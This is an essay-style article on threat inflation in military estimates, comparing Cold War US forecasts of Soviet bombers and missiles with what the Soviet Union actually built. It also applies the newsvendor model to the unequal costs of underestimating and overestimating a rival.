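# Threat inflation and worst-case planning in estimates of rival military capability

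## Estimates of military capability and when they count as inflated

Threat inflation is the practice of presenting a threat as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Scholars of foreign policy use the term mostly for military threats, when a government, an armed service or a politician claims more about a rival's forces than anyone knows. Defence planning is prone to threat inflation because it relies on estimates. Governments must decide years ahead how many aircraft, missiles and soldiers to pay for, and the right number depends on a rival's current and future forces, which the rival tries to hide.

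Much of what historians know about such estimates comes from the Cold War. The United States regularly recorded its estimates of Soviet forces and later declassified many of them, so they can be compared with what the Soviet Union built. The record includes serious underestimates as well as famous exaggerations, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that American officials feared but that did not exist. A rival's strength in artificial intelligence is now similarly hard to estimate, because much of it lies in software and know-how that satellites cannot photograph.

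### What goes into an estimate

Even a rival's current strength can be hard to estimate. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third from their current strength of 3,624,000. The American estimate of Soviet strength was then 4,325,000, about 700,000 higher. Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that some analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and that the agency's director ordered a review. It led to large cuts in some of the estimate's smaller entries, such as coastal artillery.

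A projection, which is an estimate of what the rival will have in some years' time, is harder still because the forces do not exist yet. Analysts have to reason from factories, weapons tests and assumptions about what the rival thinks it needs. In the mid-1950s American estimators forecast far more Soviet heavy bombers than ever appeared, and Garthoff blames thin information about Soviet aviation and wrong assumptions about Soviet military "requirements". He adds a criticism that applies to projections in general, which is that American estimators almost never allowed for the possibility that Soviet programmes were partly a response to American ones. They treated the future Soviet force as fixed, when it depended partly on what the United States did next.

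Estimators also separate capability, meaning what a force could do, from intention, meaning what its leaders plan to do with it. An estimate of one can change while the other stays the same. In April 1950 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, and judged that such a stock would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Two months later, under pressure, the CIA dropped its judgment about an attack but kept the figure of 200. Views about intention also affect projections of capability, since a rival's future numbers depend on what it is trying to achieve. In March 1963, in the State Department's edition of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, the agencies reported no sign that Moscow was trying even to match the United States in weapons for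 intercontinental attack. An estimator who accepted that judgment would forecast a modest Soviet missile force.

Estimates of military capability draw on two broad kinds of evidence. Technical evidence includes radar, intercepted signals and photographs. From the mid-1950s, American stations in Turkey watched the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar and U-2 aircraft photographed bomber factories. In 1961, satellite pictures did more than anything else to end the missile-gap scare. Human and documentary evidence includes defectors, captured or stolen papers, leaders' speeches and, in the early years, German scientists returning from work in the Soviet Union. Photographs can show large objects in the open but reveal little about a rival's purposes. Defectors and documents may reveal those purposes, but they can be mistaken, out of date or planted.

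Additional evidence does not always bring analysts closer to agreement. For a long stretch of 1958 and 1959, the Soviet Union stopped testing its first intercontinental missile. Air Force analysts concluded that the missile had no problems and was already being deployed. Analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy concluded that it did have problems, and according to Garthoff they were right.

### The American agencies and the National Intelligence Estimate

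The CIA, founded in 1947, worked alongside the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force. By a general understanding, each service took the lead in its own field, so Air Force officers did most of the early work on Soviet bombers and missiles. Through most of the 1950s, the services supplied the raw estimates of Soviet forces and the CIA edited them. Abbot Smith explains in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* that the armed forces also had a tested routine for deciding what they needed to know about an enemy, and that the CIA, which had nothing comparable, frequently borrowed it.

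The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was outside these agencies. According to the White House's short history, *The President's Intelligence Advisory Board*, President Eisenhower set up the first version in 1956 because he wanted candid appraisals of intelligence work from respected outsiders. Kennedy gave it the name used here in 1961, Carter abolished it in 1977 and Reagan brought it back in 1981. The board reviewed estimates but did not write them. Its members' dissatisfaction with estimates of Soviet strength helped bring about the outside review of 1976, which included the panel known as Team B.

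The main product of the system is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents noted. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced it in 1950, soon after he became Director of Central Intelligence, the official who headed both the CIA and the wider group of agencies. In the classic process, a central office sent the agencies a list of questions, and they replied with written contributions, which the office's staff turned into a draft. Representatives of the agencies then met to argue over the draft paragraph by paragraph. Finally, the heads of the agencies considered it at a meeting chaired by the Director. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and a big one on Soviet forces could take six to eight months.

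Sherman Kent, who ran the central office for most of its life, stressed in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976) that the estimate belonged to the Director. The agency chiefs could try to persuade him, but even a majority of them could not outvote him. He could not make them concur either, and a chief who could not accept the text recorded his own view in a footnote. These footnotes are valuable to historians because they preserve how others read the same evidence at the time. It is less clear how much they helped the officials who read them. Robert Carlin, in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005), drew on a career in the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau to argue that flagging disagreement in this way rarely seems to work.

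The arrangement remains broadly in place. *Intelligence Estimates* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes a process in which the National Intelligence Council drafts the papers, the Director of National Intelligence, a newer post, is responsible for the conclusions, and agencies may still add alternative views.

### Inflation and the things that resemble it

The standard definition of threat inflation comes from Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays that followed the Iraq war. They define it as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". *Democratic Alarmism*, a paper in political philosophy, distinguishes between exaggerating a threat's severity, its nearness in space or time, and its probability.

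Scholars disagree about whether speakers must know they are exaggerating for their claims to count as threat inflation. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Brett Rosenberg (2025) reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for officials who appeal to fear because they sincerely believe the danger is massive. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the libertarian Cato Institute, counts any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and points out that true statements can do this. In his example, a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire hears a warning about avalanches, with true stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies, but doesn't hear how remote the danger is where he is standing.

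A hypothetical case helps distinguish inflation from other causes of high estimates. Suppose a state wants to know how many long-range missiles its rival has. Its satellites have photographed 80. Its analysts calculate from the size of the rival's factory that the rival cannot have more than 200. They estimate that the most likely number is 120, based on how busy the factory seems and how many crews are in training.

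The figure of 120 is the best estimate, the analysts' judgment of what is most likely true, with no safety margin added. The figure of 200 is the worst-case estimate, the largest capability that the evidence does not rule out. If the analysts write "probably about 120, and at most 200", they have not inflated anything, because they have given both estimates and labeled each one.

The defence minister reads this and orders enough shelters to survive an attack by 200 missiles. This is worst-case planning, which means choosing forces or policies to cope with the worst plausible case, whatever the best estimate is. The minister may agree that 120 is the likeliest number. A critic could call the shelters a waste of money, and the reply would depend on whether guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high, but the minister has made no unsupported claim about the rival.

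Now suppose that the rival's archives open thirty years later and show that it had 80 missiles all along, and that the factory had been making something else. The analysts' estimate of 120 was 40 too high, but this was an honest error because it was a fair reading of what they could see. Suppose instead that the rival had wanted to look stronger than it was. Its leader boasted of 200 missiles, its army set out plywood dummies for the satellites, and the analysts raised their best estimate to 170. Here the excess came from the rival's bluff, since the analysts reported what the evidence supported and the rival had tampered with it.

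The minister inflates the threat if he tells parliament that the enemy has 200 missiles. He also does so, less obviously, if he says that the enemy "may have as many as 200" and leaves out the 120. That statement is literally accurate but misleads in the same way as Friedman's avalanche example. Both statements would still be inflated if the archives eventually showed that the rival did have 200, because the minister had no grounds for thinking so when he spoke. A claim is inflated if it goes beyond what the evidence at the time supported, and wrong if it does not match the facts, so a claim that is not inflated can still turn out to be false.

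Real estimates are seldom as well labelled as the one in the example. According to Garthoff, American officials never directly addressed whether policy should respond to the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging their estimates towards the worst plausible case, because they thought this prudent. Between 1946 and 1952, a series of papers described what Soviet forces could do in an attack on the West under worst-case assumptions. The papers usually set the attack eighteen months to two years ahead, moving the date later each year, and did not assess how likely war was.

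Part of the harm is that a safety margin can be added twice. If a padded figure of 200 appears where the reader expects the best estimate, a careful minister may add his own margin and plan for 300. Nobody has lied, and by Rosenberg's definition nobody has inflated anything. The broader definition seems more useful for judging estimates, because a padded figure misleads its reader just as much whatever its author intended, and motives are the hardest part of the record to recover. Rosenberg concedes that inflation and sincere emphasis are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intent.

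### Who counts as disinterested

The weak point of the definition is the word "disinterested", which requires a comparison with the judgment of someone who has nothing to gain. Few people in this field fit that description. An air force that wants bombers has a stake in how many bombers the enemy is thought to have. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives can shape the conclusions of National Intelligence Estimates when a judgment about threats has large implications for American forces. The CIA did not buy bombers, but in 1950 it gave way on Soviet intentions when the other agencies pressed it. Outside reviewers also have opinions, and are often chosen because of them.

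People who accuse others of inflating threats have commitments too. The Cato Institute argues for a smaller American military role in the world, and exaggerated threats would make that harder to achieve. In his Cato Institute chapter, Friedman suspects academics of blaming too many failures on misperception because they can offer to correct it. He also describes how an air force might expose an army's exaggeration for fear of losing some of its own budget to the army, in which case the correction would be self-interested but still right.

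This last example suggests that the difficulty can be avoided by applying the standard to the reasoning rather than the reasoner. One can ask whether a conclusion follows from the stated evidence and assumptions, and whether it would still look sound to somebody who did not know which budget it helped. Some disagreement will remain, because fair-minded people bring different assumptions about a rival to the same photographs, as the dispute over the pause in Soviet missile tests showed. The standard will therefore yield a range of acceptable answers. The charge of inflation is safest against claims that fall outside that range or rest on a hidden assumption.

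Inflation is also hard to show without relying on hindsight. The true number is unknown when an estimate is made, and it may stay unknown for years. In the late 1950s Kent's office spent almost three years checking about a hundred of its old estimates against later events. This worked fairly well for things that can be counted, such as the date a new weapon entered service. For much else, the staff could check an old estimate only against a newer one, and they were relieved when their superiors let the project lapse. Outsiders could not check the estimates systematically until the Cold War ended. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*, a published selection of the estimates, dates the opening of the files from a promise by the agency's director in February 1992, and 80 more estimates on Soviet strategic forces followed in November 1994.

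Hindsight can also mislead. *Democratic Alarmism* cites a paradox from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, that a warning that averts a danger will later look like scaremongering. Military projections can be misjudged in the same way. If a rival abandons a missile programme because the other side responded to it, the final count may look the same as if the rival had never meant to build the missiles.

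Learning the facts afterwards does not settle whether anyone inflated an estimate. Nobody now seriously disputes that the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which the agencies produced in four weeks, was badly wrong in important parts. But scholars still disagree about what kind of failure the case for war involved. In her 2011 review of Thrall and Cramer's collection, Sarah Kreps contrasts two of its contributors. Robert Jervis argues that the belief in Iraqi weapons was a plausible reading of scattered evidence, given Saddam Hussein's history, and that almost everyone shared it. Chaim Kaufmann argues that the Bush administration had already decided on its policy and picked intelligence assessments for their political usefulness. They agree that the weapons were not there but disagree about what officials knew and did beforehand.

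The better evidence of inflation concerns what the speaker knew at the time. Historians can compare what a leader told the public with that month's secret estimate, and they can read the dissenting footnotes to see whether others with the same files thought the claim too strong. Occasionally, participants confess. Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that selling the early Cold War to Americans had sometimes taken language that was "clearer than truth". According to another Cato Institute essay, General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, admitted years afterwards that his superiors had asked him for his 1948 cable warning that war might come suddenly. Such evidence tends to surface decades late, and few officials are as frank as Acheson.

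### The charge of studying only exaggerated cases

Kreps warns that conclusions from the Iraq case alone may lead scholars to predict threat inflation more often than it happens. Scholars who look only at overestimates also can't tell whether a proposed cause explains them. For example, someone might attribute an overestimate to the Air Force's wish for more bombers, but the Air Force presumably also wanted more bombers in the years when the estimates were too low. A cause that is always present can't by itself explain why some estimates erred upward and others downward.

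Kreps offers a partial defence of studying a single war, since research has to trade depth against breadth and a close study of one case can be a first step towards comparing many. A fuller answer is to examine a whole series of estimates, whichever way they erred, and this is possible with American estimates of Soviet forces. Garthoff's list of mistakes from the 1950s includes overcounts of submarines and fighters and undercounts of soldiers and medium bombers. For the 1960s, the CIA's official history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, finds that the projections underestimated the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. Even writers who think inflation is an American habit concede that underestimates happen and can be terrible. The Cato Institute essay gives Europe's slow response to Hitler as its example.

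Another way to avoid selecting cases by their outcome is to study perception directly, in subjects who were not chosen because they had exaggerated something. *The Damocles Delusion* combines experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and a large body of text from American foreign-policy elites of the Cold War. It finds that a sense of power makes people see more threat, because powerful people rely more on gut feeling. This design shows less about official estimates, which committees write and rivals scrutinize. That process may dampen or amplify what any one member feels.

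Thrall and Cramer group the explanations of threat inflation into four families. Realist accounts begin with the distribution of power among states. In Friedman's version for the Cato Institute, a country as strong and safe as the United States is free to pursue wide ambitions abroad, and its leaders exaggerate dangers to win support for them. Domestic-political accounts point to the agencies, firms and politicians who gain from a larger threat, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to organise against. Psychological accounts cite ordinary habits of judgment, such as the "hawkish biases" that Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon describe, which incline people to suspect a rival and to see its actions as more dangerous than a detached observer would. Constructivists hold that states and other groups produce threats through dialogue and interaction, a view that *Perspectives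 on security threat politics* reports is widespread among scholars of security. They therefore ask how a country comes to see one neighbour's missiles as a threat but not another's.

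## American estimates of Soviet forces compared with what was built

The "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range bombers, and the missile gap that followed are the standard evidence for the common charge that American intelligence overstated Soviet strength during the Cold War. Both were serious errors, but together they cover about six years of a contest that lasted more than forty. The table below compares them with other forecasts, including some that few people remember because they caused no scandal.

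The figures in this table come from Garthoff, who compared declassified estimates with later counts. For missiles, they are numbers of launchers.

| Date of estimate | Estimate or forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | 4 to 4.5 million men in the armed forces | Nearly 6 million in 1952–53 | Too low |
| 1954 | 850 tankers to refuel bombers by 1959 | About 70 at most | Too high |
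| 1954–57 | About 700 medium jet bombers by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Too low |
| 1955–57 | 700 to 800 heavy bombers | 150 at most, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| February 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range missiles from mid-1961 | 709 in 1964 | Too low |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 intercontinental missiles by mid-1964 | About 209 | Too high |
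| October 1964 | 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 intercontinental missiles by mid-1975 | 1,601 | Too low |
| Late 1960s | Up to 7,000 launchers for missile defence | 100 at most, under a treaty limit | Too high |
| 1972 | A new heavy bomber in service in 1978 | 1988 | Too high |
| 1975 | New aircraft to replace 94% of old heavy bombers by 1985 | About 15% | Too high |
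| 1976–83 | Military spending growing 4 to 5% a year | About 2% a year | Too high |

Eight of the thirteen estimates were too high and five were too low. That tally deserves little weight, because the cases were not chosen at random and some matter far more than others. The sizes of the errors are more informative. The December 1957 forecast is notorious because it allowed for 500 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the October 1964 forecast missed by more missiles. Even its upper figure was 671 too low, while the 1957 figure was 496 too high.

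The errors also went in the same direction for years at a time. In the 1950s, estimators overestimated the weapons that could reach the United States. They underestimated them for most of the 1960s and overestimated them again from the mid-1970s. Their forecasts for bombers and missiles that could reach only Europe and Asia were too low from 1954 until about 1962.

### The bomber gap

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that reconstructs how the American forecast of Soviet bomber numbers grew. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union must have about twice that many. They knew the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers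 would get faster with practice as American aircraft workers did, and that a second factory would follow. The National Intelligence Estimate of 1956 concluded that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. American studies of targets suggested that an attack on the United States would take roughly that number, so the forecast seemed to fit what analysts already believed about Soviet aims.

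The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet weapons at the time, but a small economic staff under Edward Proctor was responsible for estimating their cost. Proctor's analysts were used to reading serial numbers on Soviet goods, so they checked the tail numbers on the Bison bombers in the attachés' photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. This halved the estimated production rate and suggested that Moscow was not rushing to build 500 bombers.

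Garthoff credits the U-2's pictures of aircraft factories, together with the CIA's analysis, with deflating the bomber gap by 1958. Kaplan thinks the evidence alone had led only to a stalemate, which ended when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Air Force and the CIA could then agree that Moscow had switched its effort from bombers to missiles. The accounts are compatible. The evidence showed that the predicted bombers did not exist, and Sputnik let people accept this without giving up their belief that Moscow was building a large force to attack the United States.

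### The missile gap

That belief carried over into the missile forecasts. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) and kept the figure of 500. Estimates made between 1954 and March 1957 had the first Soviet ICBMs ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Estimates made after Sputnik put the date at 1958 or 1959.

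Agencies with much the same evidence made very different forecasts. The figures below, from Bird and Bird, are all for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91 intercontinental launchers.

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or agreed text | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |

Every figure was too high, including those of the Army and Navy. The Air Force, which wanted money for a large missile force of its own, always gave the highest estimate. In June 1961 it forecast up to 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

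The U-2 could not settle this argument because it had photographed the missile test ranges but not most of the places where operational missiles might be. In the spring of 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of such an effort. The Air Force answered that the collection effort was missing the evidence. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several of the suspected sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

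In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite, part of a programme called CORONA, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were coarser, but they covered so much ground that failing to find missiles began to count as evidence that they were not there. As coverage grew through the summer of 1961, suspected sites turned out to be something else or in the early stages of construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile reported that Khrushchev's missile claims were a bluff. The agreed estimate of current strength was 50 to 100 launchers in June and 10 to 25 in September, which was still above the true figure of four. The first Soviet intercontinental missile had been too unwieldy to deploy widely, and Moscow had decided to wait for later models.

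### The underestimates of the 1960s

While the agencies argued about missiles aimed at the United States, they failed to foresee several hundred aimed at Europe and Asia. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and would then stop. As construction continued, they raised the expected ceiling to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September and 550–650 in July 1962. They did not settle on the correct range, 700–750, until March 1963, when the Soviet Union had already finished about 600 launchers and was building another 75.

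Garthoff blames these errors more on misjudging what Soviet planners wanted than on missing information. American estimators cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and regarded forces facing Europe as peripheral. In 1963 they admitted that they had difficulty understanding why the Soviets gave those forces such priority. Soviet leaders did not see Europe as peripheral, with American and NATO nuclear forces based close to their borders.

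From 1963, the estimates of future intercontinental missiles were too low as well. That October, the agencies forecast 400 to 700 by 1969, when the Soviet Union had 858. A year later they forecast the same range for 1970, which was too low by far more. The 1965 estimate rested on an explicit assumption that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", for which a few hundred well-protected missiles would have been enough. But the United States, which also said it wanted deterrence, had chosen to build more than 1,000. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators thought the Soviet Union would settle for fewer.

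Satellites did not prevent this error because they could photograph only what already existed. Garthoff judges that from the early 1960s on, estimates of current Soviet forces were generally accurate and the mistakes were in the projections. The CIA's chief historian, Kay Oliver, makes the same distinction in her foreword to *Intentions and Capabilities*, edited by Steury (1996).

In 1964 the Air Force again gave the highest estimate, 600 to 900 Soviet missiles by 1970, and this time it was the closest. In 1966 it correctly dissented from the view that the Soviet Union would accept having fewer missiles than the United States. If an agency always estimates high, its accuracy depends largely on whether the true number happens to be high, so its record in any one period is weak evidence of how good its judgment is.

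### Wohlstetter's challenge

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter used the low forecasts of the 1960s to argue, in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), that the United States had "systematically underestimated" Soviet deployments, and for much longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. He was attacking the theory, summarised in his sequel *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), that the United States always expects Soviet programmes to be larger than they turn out to be and then adds a further margin for the worst case. According to this theory, it discovers the error only after it has committed itself to an oversized force.

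To test the theory, Wohlstetter collected 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the annual statements of American defence secretaries between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with later official counts. He preferred these statements to the intelligence estimates because they gave precise figures and the secretaries used them to justify spending. The top of the range was also supposed to be higher than anything in the national estimates, so exaggeration should have been easy to find. But in February 1962, for example, the forecast was 350 to 650 intercontinental launchers by mid-1967, and by Garthoff's count the Soviet Union then had nearly 700. Wohlstetter added that even during the missile gap, forecasts of medium- and intermediate-range missiles had been too low by roughly as much as forecasts of intercontinental ones had been too high.

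He also doubted that an overestimate must lead to more weapons. A very large threat can make an expensive response look futile. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for much of the 1960s, used this as his main argument against building a large missile defence.

The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes the long argument that the two articles set off in the journal that published them. An article in The New York Review of Books answered that the previous twenty years showed "quite the reverse" of consistent underestimation. That reply goes too far, because the forecasts of the 1960s were low. A better answer is that Wohlstetter's sample begins just after the missile gap collapsed and ends in 1972, so it covers the period that Garthoff calls the notable exception to a general tendency to overestimate. Wohlstetter showed that American estimates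 were not always too high, but could not show from one decade that underestimation was the rule.

Wohlstetter's timing was also unlucky because, according to Garthoff, every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. His argument still has supporters. A study from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) builds on his work to dispute the claim that American arms programmes provoke rivals into building more.

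### The agencies' own reviews

From 1955 to 1962, Kent's office checked its past estimates in about 150 "validity studies", most of which found that the main judgments had held up. The exercise was larger than Kent later remembered, and his office was relieved to drop it. Abbot Smith, by then Kent's deputy, wrote one of the most searching studies in 1958, covering more than 80 estimates of the Soviet Union made since 1950. He found three "truly serious" errors. The estimators had failed to foresee the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. None of these errors concerned the number of weapons. Smith thought the most important mistakes came from resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

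A 1972 review of the 1967 estimates, which covered the Soviet Union and other countries, found that judgments about what forces could do at the time had held up well. Forecasts of future force levels were sometimes accurate and sometimes far off, as Garthoff's figures also show.

In April 1989, CIA analysts produced the most critical review of the forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. Garthoff draws on it heavily for the years after 1974. The estimates had overstated the initial deployment of ten of 17 new or modernised weapon systems and understated that of only one. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections in the 1970s gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. Garthoff puts the total number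 of Soviet long-range warheads in 1990, including those on submarines and bombers, at 10,700.

By 1982, CIA analysts had noticed that forecasts for individual Soviet weapons programmes looked reasonable on their own but together described more weapons than the Soviet Union could buy without a huge and unlikely rise in spending. The analysts could not tell which programmes Moscow would cut. By 1986 they had developed a method that used thousands of simulations to bring the total down to a more likely level. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote in that year's estimate to explain the problem, but the estimate was issued without it and the overestimates continued.

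The record supports Garthoff's verdict that the estimates overstated the Soviet threat more often than they understated it, and it shows that correcting one error could lead to the opposite one. Garthoff argues that the low missile forecasts of 1963–68 left estimators more worried about Soviet forces in the following decade, which helped to produce what he calls a second missile gap, a fear that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American ones in their silos. Estimates of that accuracy were too low in the early 1970s. From 1977 to 1980 they were too high, as were Team B's. Garthoff suspects that overcompensation was partly to blame, though some Soviet tests had also gone better than expected. In 1978 the agencies thought that the main American land-based missile force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. By the mid-1980s they had revised their figures and moved the date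 to the early 1990s.

The similar, earlier swing from the missile gap to the low forecasts of the 1960s may have had a different cause. Garthoff attributes those forecasts to the estimators' assumption that Moscow wanted only a modest deterrent. He doesn't suggest that embarrassment over the missile gap made them too cautious.

### Russia before 2022

Most of these errors concerned how many weapons the Soviet Union would have and when, while more recent overestimates of Russia mainly concerned how well its army would fight. Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days. Russian forces failed to take the city and had withdrawn from the area around it by early April. In *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and the Resulting Nuclear Paradox*, Lyle Goldstein (2022) argues that Russia proved weaker in conventional forces than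 many Americans had imagined. He concludes that the war gives no reason to enlarge the Pentagon's budget, and warns that a NATO build-up in Europe could lead Moscow to rely more on its nuclear weapons.

It is harder to say whether the earlier view of Russia was inflated or an honest mistake. Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but the political scientist Richard Betts, commenting on Garthoff's chapter, pointed out that training and fighting ability are difficult to quantify in conventional forces. The estimates from before the invasion also remain largely classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the outcome as Garthoff did for the Soviet Union. Goldstein's paper appeared less than seven months into the war, which was early to judge how the Russian army would develop. In 1961 American analysts correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles,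 but within two years they were underestimating how many it would build.

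## The unequal costs of guessing too low and guessing too high

American estimates of Soviet forces were too high more often than they were too low, and one explanation requires neither dishonesty nor a wish for bigger budgets. Underestimating a rival may do much more harm than overestimating it, and a careful person who can't avoid mistakes will prefer the less harmful kind. The difference between the two expected harms is the cost asymmetry. The argument from it has four steps:

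1. A government must decide how much to prepare for before it knows how strong its rival is.
2. If it prepares for too little, it may lose a war or tempt the rival to start one.
3. If it prepares for too much, it wastes some money.
4. Losing a war is far worse than wasting money, so the government should prepare for more than it thinks most likely.

According to Garthoff, American intelligence officers thought that an underestimate "could bring disaster and defeat", while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". He counts this reasoning among the main causes of the missile gap, along with a lack of information about Soviet missiles.

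History supports the fear that underestimating a rival can lead to defeat. In August 1941, seven weeks into the German invasion of the Soviet Union, General Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that Germany had reckoned on about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. The invasion stalled that winter. The claim that an overestimate wastes only money is much easier to dispute. Buying too much fire insurance wastes money without making a fire more likely, but extra weapons might make a war more likely, or at least give the rival a reason to build more of its own.

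### The size of the margin

The four steps leave open how far above the most likely figure a government should go. Economists and operations researchers have solved a problem with the same structure, in which a newsagent must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. An online guide, *The Newsvendor Problem*, traces the idea to Edgeworth in 1888 and its formal statement to Arrow, Harris and Marschak in 1951. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and marks down any leftovers to $40. It misses out on $25 of profit for each ornament it could have sold but didn't stock, and loses $15 on each one left over. Because running out costs more per ornament than overstocking, the shop should order somewhat more than it expects to sell.

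For a defence ministry, let c_u be the cost of each unit by which its preparations fall short of the rival's strength, and c_o the cost of each unit of excess. Let F(Q) be the probability that the rival's strength is no greater than Q. If the ministry is already prepared for Q, one more unit saves c_u when the rival turns out to be stronger than Q, which has probability 1 − F(Q). Otherwise the extra unit wastes c_o. The ministry should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste, so that c_u × (1 − F(Q)) = c_o × F(Q). Rearranging gives

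F(Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

*Notes on the Newsvendor Model* calls the fraction on the right the critical ratio. For the shop it is 25/40, so the shop should stock enough to have at least a 62.5% chance of meeting all demand. A ministry that thinks being one unit short is nine times as bad as having one too many has a ratio of 9/10. It should prepare for the 90th percentile, the level the rival has only a one in ten chance of exceeding.

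The table applies the formula to a rival whose strength has a median estimate of 100, with uncertainty that follows a normal distribution.

| Cost of a missing unit compared with a surplus unit | Percentile to prepare for | Level if the standard deviation is 10 | Level if the standard deviation is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 25th | 93 | 66 |
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 107 | 134 |
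| 9 to 1 | 90th | 113 | 164 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 123 | 216 |

At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the ministry prepares for about 113 if its information is good and about 164 if it is poor, even though the rival's most likely strength is the same in both cases. Better intelligence therefore shrinks the margin even if nobody becomes more willing to take risks, and secrecy enlarges it, whether the rival is hiding missiles or software. *Action, Reaction* (2014), an Arms Control Wonk essay by the arms-control writer Michael Krepon, quotes George Rathjens, a scientist who had served on defence advisory panels and who argued in 1969 that the arms race could not slow down unless each side became less uncertain about the other.

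Uncertainty also depends on what the government wants its forces to do. In the arms-race theory that Wohlstetter attacked, a government faces little uncertainty if its forces are meant to retaliate against cities, which are few and stay where they are. It faces much more if they are meant to destroy the rival's missiles, because the rival can build more or hide them.

The formula assumes that every missing unit does the same harm, which is seldom true of military forces. A small army that falls one division short may lose a war, while a shortfall of a hundred nuclear weapons may matter little to a country with thousands. In the 1960s the United States underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces by several hundred launchers and suffered no defeat. An official memorandum in the National Security Archive, written when Washington expected the Soviet force to pass 1,000 missiles, said the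 American deterrent would be adequate "even against quite unlikely increases in the threat". The case for a large margin is therefore weaker when a country already has one.

### McNamara's speech of September 1967

McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) is the best-known official use of this reasoning to decide the size of a force. In San Francisco on 18 September, the defence secretary said that American estimates of an aggressor's capabilities and intentions had to be conservative, and that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it". He said the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise attack by all of the enemy's nuclear forces and still destroy the attacker's society.

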